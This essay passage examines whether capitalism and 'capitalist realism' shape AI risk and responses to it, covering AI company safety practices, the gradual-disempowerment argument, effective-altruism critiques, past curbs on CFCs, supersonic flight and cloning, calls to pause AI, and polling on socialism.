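Comparing two companies that both seek profit could not show that the pressure to make a profit is harmless. If everyone in a village smoked, a doctor could find out why some villagers have worse lungs than others, but not what smoking does to all of them. To learn how the pursuit of profit affects AI, researchers would have to compare these companies' models with models from developers who did not seek profit, such as the Swiss team behind Apertus.

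Companies differ in their safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possibly critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, which had usually been the more cautious of the two in public, said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By early September OpenAI was planning to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A company can therefore slow down by itself, but OpenAI's delay was short.

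Axios also describes a set of safety grades in which Anthropic and OpenAI received As and Bs for sharing information and assessing risks, while Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were far behind. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failed one category because they published no safety framework. The Chinese state guides its economy much more than the American government does, but that guidance had evidently not led them to publish one. These companies also compete for users, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the state from the effect of the market.

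### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system did what its user asked. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. But Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that institutions have always needed people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumers' spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey.

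They argue that nobody notices how much the need for human workers protects people, because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that do not. Governments will collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so they will have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Once machines do the work of police officers and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse an unjust order. Each step may look like an improvement at the time because crime falls and services get better. People might also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

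Markets drive much of this process, so the fear is partly about capitalism. But states compete too, and a country that kept people in its offices and army for those people's benefit might fall behind one that didn't. Butterick makes a similar argument about AI and democracy, with more emphasis on private companies. Kulveit and colleagues explain in more detail why public ownership might not help. Suppose the state taxes the profits of AI companies, or takes the companies over, and pays everyone an income. This solves poverty, but citizens who used to support the state through their taxes now depend on it for their living. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the burden of keeping the economy aligned with people's interests has shifted onto the state, just when the state needs those people less.

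Ownership could still make some difference. Someone with a legal right to a share of AI's profits is in a stronger position than someone who receives an allowance that officials can cut. But that right would depend on courts, and on a government willing to obey them. Voters might protect both the right and the courts if they acted before their work lost its value, while they could still strike or withhold taxes.

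The legal scholar Scott Veitch also thinks that a change of political system would not be enough. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) blames market competition for the rush to develop AI, and calls the investment in it a bet that human labour will lose value. But he argues that autonomous AI, once it is part of how governments work, will escape the control of democratic and authoritarian states alike, because the law cannot hold a program responsible. He overstates the legal difficulty. A dog cannot be a defendant either, but courts can make its owner pay for a bite. His argument is stronger where nobody can identify the owner, or where a government depends on a system too heavily to dare switch it off.

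*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, questions a different assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. Improving AI takes chip factories, power stations, trained engineers and investors who trust contracts. If AI weakened the institutions that supply these things, its progress might stall, which would give people time to respond. This objection is stronger against scenarios in which institutions break down than against Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, in which factories, courts and ministries keep working efficiently but respond less and less to what people want.

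## Whether capitalist realism limits the responses people consider

People who warn that AI could end humanity mostly propose better training methods, tests before release, and safety policies for AI companies. Few propose a different economy, even when they blame competition for the danger. Some critics conclude that these people can imagine the end of the world in detail but not the end of capitalism. Garrison Lovely's article takes both possibilities seriously, though he was unusual in doing so.

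### The charge against writers on catastrophe

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and many work on risks from AI. A contributor to the movement's online forum applied Fisher's term to that work and suggested that years of warnings might have attracted investment to AI and sped up its development. On this view, a real solution would have to change the incentives that reward companies for growing in ways that put everyone else at risk.

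*Capitalism, power and epistemology*, an essay posted on the forum in 2022, offers an explanation for the omission. Effective altruists compare options they can measure and choose the one that achieves more for the same money. The essay calls this a capitalist way of thinking and argues that people who think this way cannot consider solutions from outside capitalism, because nobody can rank those solutions with confidence. It compares the movement's work to that of food banks, which feed people efficiently but do not address why they are hungry.

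Soviet planners compared measurable options, and so does any public hospital with too few beds, so the practice is not peculiar to capitalism. The essay's point about evidence is more convincing. A charity can test mosquito nets by giving them to some villages and not others, then counting malaria cases, but nobody can randomly assign countries to economic systems. A movement that trusts experiments most will therefore tend to favour small changes over large ones, regardless of which would do more good.

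Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a related criticism of their own field, the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In *Democratising Risk*, they argued that the field's most influential writers treat dangerous inventions as if they arrive by themselves. Nick Bostrom had conjectured that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Writers who believe this seldom ask how to stop an invention. They instead recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubted that anyone could predict years ahead which inventions would be safer, or that such fine control would be easier than a ban.

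They were criticising technological determinism rather than capitalism, but they complained that the field gives less attention to changing the political and economic causes of risk. To show that such causes matter, they pointed to the early industrial revolution, when water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines. Factory owners chose steam anyway because they could put the engines in towns full of people desperate for work.

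Cremer and Kemp also noticed that the same writers are often willing to stop risky research in biology. They found no convincing argument that a ban would be easier in biology than in AI. They suspected that the writers treat the two fields differently because advanced AI is central to the future many of them hope for, while experiments on dangerous viruses are not. The difference may also arise because governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, so a ban in biology would extend existing rules.

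Their best example is Bostrom's discussion of what a world full of easily made weapons would require. He described a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear, and officers who would monitor the recordings and send police or drones. Bostrom presented this as a response to a hypothetical danger, but he published it in a policy journal and drew policy implications from it. In an article for the public, he called giving up technological development "hardly realistic". Since he could imagine monitoring every person on Earth, the limit on his political imagination applies more selectively, to the idea of leaving a technology unbuilt.

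### "Not tractable"

One reply in online discussions of AI risk is that companies will build dangerous AI because of capitalism, but there is no use in saying so. On this view, nobody can get rid of capitalism, and effort should go where it might succeed.

An invented example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent. Ending capitalism would halve that chance, but a campaign to do so has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. A law requiring independent tests would reduce the risk by only a fiftieth, but a campaign for it has one chance in 20.

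Ending capitalism: 5 percentage points × 1/10,000 = 0.0005 points

Independent tests: 0.2 percentage points × 1/20 = 0.01 points

The campaign for tests does twenty times as much good on average, but that figure depends on the one-in-10,000 chance, which nobody knows how to measure. People who believe the chance is tiny will not try, which keeps it tiny. Fisher described the same self-fulfilling belief in his students and called it reflexive impotence.

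The reply can therefore be sound prioritising or capitalist realism, depending on who gives it. Somebody who is setting priorities can say what would change their estimate, and will consider steps that fall short of ending capitalism, such as a public AI laboratory or laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause. Fisher's description applies to people who say "intractable" and end the discussion before anyone has made an estimate. Lack of time is a better argument for the reply than hopelessness. A person who expects dangerous AI within five years cannot wait for a new economic system, which might not stop rival governments from racing to build AI anyway.

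People may instead keep capitalism because they have compared it with the alternatives. In a comment on *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, a post announcing a socialist critique of effective altruism, one reader objects that the overwhelming majority of economists broadly favour private ownership and markets, and that the claim that capitalism causes poverty is hard to reconcile with history since the industrial revolution. This is a fair answer to Fisher, because someone who has studied the alternatives and rejected them has not failed to imagine them. It is less conclusive about AI, because economists who favour markets also accept that markets can fail, as they do with pollution, and an AI catastrophe would be an extreme case of that.

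### Companies that imagine the end of money

Some people at the centre of the AI industry do talk about the end of capitalism, or something close to it. OpenAI used to warn investors on its website that they could lose all their money and should think of their investment as a donation. heise's *Investments are donations* reports a reason beyond ordinary business risk. The company was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work, and said it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Investors continued to fund the company despite the warning. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* repeated it in 2025, alongside the news that the Japanese investor SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

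The warning has since gone. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a reorganisation, announced in October 2025, that gave all shareholders the same ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company. Previously, investors' returns were capped and any surplus went to a non-profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and held 26 per cent of it when the reorganisation was completed. OpenAI's shares thus became more like those of other companies as its models grew more capable.

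The warning is an odd counterexample to Fisher. OpenAI raised the possibility that money would lose its role without describing what might replace it, who would own the machines, or how people would get food and housing. It also presented the end of the present economy as something a product would bring about, without anyone having to choose it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021). Large American companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, landowners would pay a tax at the same rate, and a national fund would share the proceeds among all adults. Altman meant to improve capitalism, but if AI left most people living on such payments instead of wages, the system would no longer be capitalism in the usual sense. The British writer Aaron Bastani went further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*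 (2019), arguing that automation and cheap solar power could supply plenty for everyone if the public controlled them. Both writers could imagine another economy, but they relied on machines to make it affordable, which leaves open what people could change before those machines exist.

The possibility of human extinction now appears in financial disclosures. In September, Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, considered what AI companies might have to tell investors now that fear of extinction had become mainstream. The next month, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

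Lawyers explain the disclosure of extinction risk as a precaution, because a company that omits a known danger may face a lawsuit. The disclosure therefore need not reflect capitalist realism, even though it lists extinction as one more risk to the share price. Investors who learn that a company's factory may flood can sell its shares and buy others, but extinction would make every investment worthless, so the risk gives them no financial reason to prefer a different company. Share prices will therefore not restrain this danger, however frankly companies describe it.

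### Profitable technologies that governments restrained

If capitalist societies could not limit a technology that makes money, fatalism would be justified. As an example of restraint, Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to try to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such methods and seems to have curtailed further research. But weather warfare had few paying customers, so it was easier to limit than a profitable technology. Refrigerants, airliners and cloning come closer to a real test, in that order.

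Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments later banned these CFCs from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones.

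The treaty addressed the incentive to defect that undermines cooperation among Alexander's fish farmers. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that refused to join, so a country gained little by staying out. From 1990, a fund helped poorer members pay for the switch to alternatives. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

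DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but supported an international limit in 1986. CFCs made up a small share of its sales, and it expected to sell the substitutes at higher prices. Firms gave up CFCs but kept their customers by selling them substitutes. The Montreal Protocol shows that competitors can stop doing something profitable without abolishing competition, provided that somebody can check on them and they have something else to sell. Finding something else to sell is harder for advanced AI, because the abilities that make it dangerous are largely the ones customers pay for.

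The United States banned supersonic airliners over land without a treaty. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City faster than sound, causing more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over the country. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, could still reach New York over the ocean, but its owners could not sell fast flights to Los Angeles.

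That ban held for half a century in the country with the world's largest aviation industry. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation agency to repeal it and set a noise limit instead. A few months earlier, the American company Boom had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. Replacing a speed limit with a noise limit is reasonable if the noise was the problem. The episode also shows that a limit can depend on the interests behind it. In 1973 the ban mainly hurt foreign manufacturers, but by 2025 an American company wanted the market.

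Human cloning is often cited, but it is the weakest of the three cases. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, the Council of Europe opened a treaty against cloning human beings in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001, with up to ten years in prison. The United States never passed a national ban on cloning people, although several states did. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few people wanted a cloned child enough to accept such odds, so societies gave up very little by holding back. Companies do sell cloning where the moral objection is weaker, and pet owners can have a dog cloned for about $50,000.

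Governments in capitalist countries imposed all of these limits through ordinary laws and treaties. This is strong evidence against Ellul and against the determinism that Cremer and Kemp criticised. It is much weaker evidence against Fisher, because the people who imposed the limits only had to imagine the existing economic system without a certain product, not a different system.

### Votes against data centres and calls to pause AI

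In November 2026 American voters opposed a much richer industry by backing local restrictions on data centres. Opponents complain that data centres raise electricity bills, use a lot of water and pollute the air.

These voters did not share the reflexive impotence of Fisher's students. They had a way to act locally, because American towns have long decided what people may build there. But a company that loses a vote in one county can build in another, or abroad, and the voters were mostly objecting to having the development nearby rather than to AI. Limits like these could still slow the industry if enough places adopt them, but nobody would have decided how fast AI should develop or who should own it.

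Calls to pause AI target the technology itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, called for an international agreement to halt the work. The complaint that people in this field will not consider stopping was fairer in 2021 than it is now, and the change shows how quickly an idea that seemed unrealistic can become respectable.

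Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that by June 2026 both companies had themselves published papers calling for a global slowdown in the most advanced AI. In the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

Fisher might have called this interpassivity, in which the company worries on its customers' behalf and everyone carries on as before. But a fish farmer who sincerely wants a law requiring filters, and will not install one alone, would probably behave the same way. A company's statements cannot show which explanation is right, but its response to a binding law that would cost it money, if a government proposed one, would be much better evidence.

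Hardly any of these proposals would change who owns AI. A pause would leave the same shareholders owning the same companies, which could resume work afterward. A pause might still prevent a disaster under any economic system, but the unchanged ownership supports a narrower version of the charge. People now readily imagine stopping AI, but they much less often discuss what kind of economic system should govern when it restarts.

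### Has capitalist realism lasted?

Fisher came to think that capitalist realism might be ending. In 2015 he suggested that it might prove to have been a thirty-year hiatus, roughly the time since the miners' defeat. He was encouraged by new left-wing parties in Greece and Spain and by the Scottish National Party. By the spring of 2016, according to *Is There No Time?*, the introduction to a conversation with him, he was particularly excited about Bernie Sanders, a self-described democratic socialist then running for president of the United States.

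The record since then is mixed. Sanders lost the nomination twice. In Britain, Labour won 40 per cent of the vote in 2017 under Jeremy Corbyn, its most left-wing leader in decades, but lost badly two years later. Governments nonetheless did things that had recently seemed unthinkable. During the pandemic, Britain paid most of the wages of millions of people who could not work, and in 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Neither government was trying to replace capitalism, which fits Fisher's prediction that capitalist realism could survive the decline of free-market politics.

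Americans' views of capitalism and socialism are changing slowly. Gallup polls cited in *Americans' embrace of socialism reaches record high* (Rothschild, 2026) show that between 2010 and 2026 the share of Americans with a positive view of capitalism fell from 61 to 55 per cent, while the share with a positive view of socialism rose from 36 to 43 per cent. The gap narrowed from 25 points to 12. In *Socialism's Positive Rating Tops 40% for First Time*, Saad (2026) notes that socialism is still rated well below "free enterprise".

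Most of the rise in positive ratings of socialism up to 2025 came from Democrats, but Saad attributes the latest increase entirely to independents, whose positive rating went from 37 to 45 per cent in a year. Among Republicans it is still below 15 per cent. While 95 per cent of Americans approve of small business, approval of big business has fallen by 14 points since 2010, so some of the discontent seems to concern large companies rather than private ownership.

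The Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University asked Americans to rate both systems from 0 to 100. It also found that most view capitalism more favourably. Beliefs about whether one person's economic gains come at other people's expense strongly predicted their ratings. This suggests that many people judge the two systems by how they think wealth arises, rather than merely absorbing a view from the atmosphere around them.

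None of this measures imagination directly. A person who likes the word "socialism" can mean a system like Denmark's. When Gallup asked Americans in 2018 what the word meant, only 17 per cent mentioned government ownership or control of the economy, half the share in 1949. On that evidence, more people approve of socialism than used to, but fewer of those who use the word mean the alternative that Fisher's definition refers to.

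Fisher's concept also has problems that polling cannot resolve. His evidence was mostly British, from the miners' strike to his own college, and he claimed only that most young Europeans and North Americans had stopped looking for alternatives. In China, by contrast, the ruling party teaches more than a billion people that they live under socialism, even though private firms employ most urban workers. Fisher had begun to look beyond Britain by the end of his life. In the introduction to his unfinished book, *Acid Communism*, he dated the start of capitalist realism to the 1973 coup in Chile, which ended Project Cybersyn. This makes his account less British, but it also changes its meaning, because Chileans lost their alternative when the army overthrew the government that was trying to build it, not because they could no longer imagine it.

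The concept is also vague. In *Capitalism is the End of the World*, the political theorist Jodi Dean, who admires Fisher, lists four features of capitalist realism: it is a resigned response to the lack of alternatives, a "pathology of the left", a matter of what people do rather than what they think, and an effect of lost faith in collective politics. Each is plausible, but they call for different evidence. If capitalist realism is a mood on the left, a survey of all Americans samples the wrong population. If it lies in what people do, their opinions hardly matter, and Dean quotes Fisher's remark that capital does "not depend on any sort of subjectively assumed belief". A defender can switch from one meaning to another when the evidence contradicts the first.

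This makes Fisher's theory even harder to refute, since he already thought that anti-capitalist opinions were compatible with it. The claim about imagination can at least be tested, though nobody seems to have done so on a large scale. Researchers could ask people to describe an economy without private owners or wages, including who would decide what to make, and then ask how long they think it would last. People who could not describe one would fit Fisher's definition. Those who described one but expected it to last only a year would be pessimists about socialism, and Fisher would need a different argument to change their minds.
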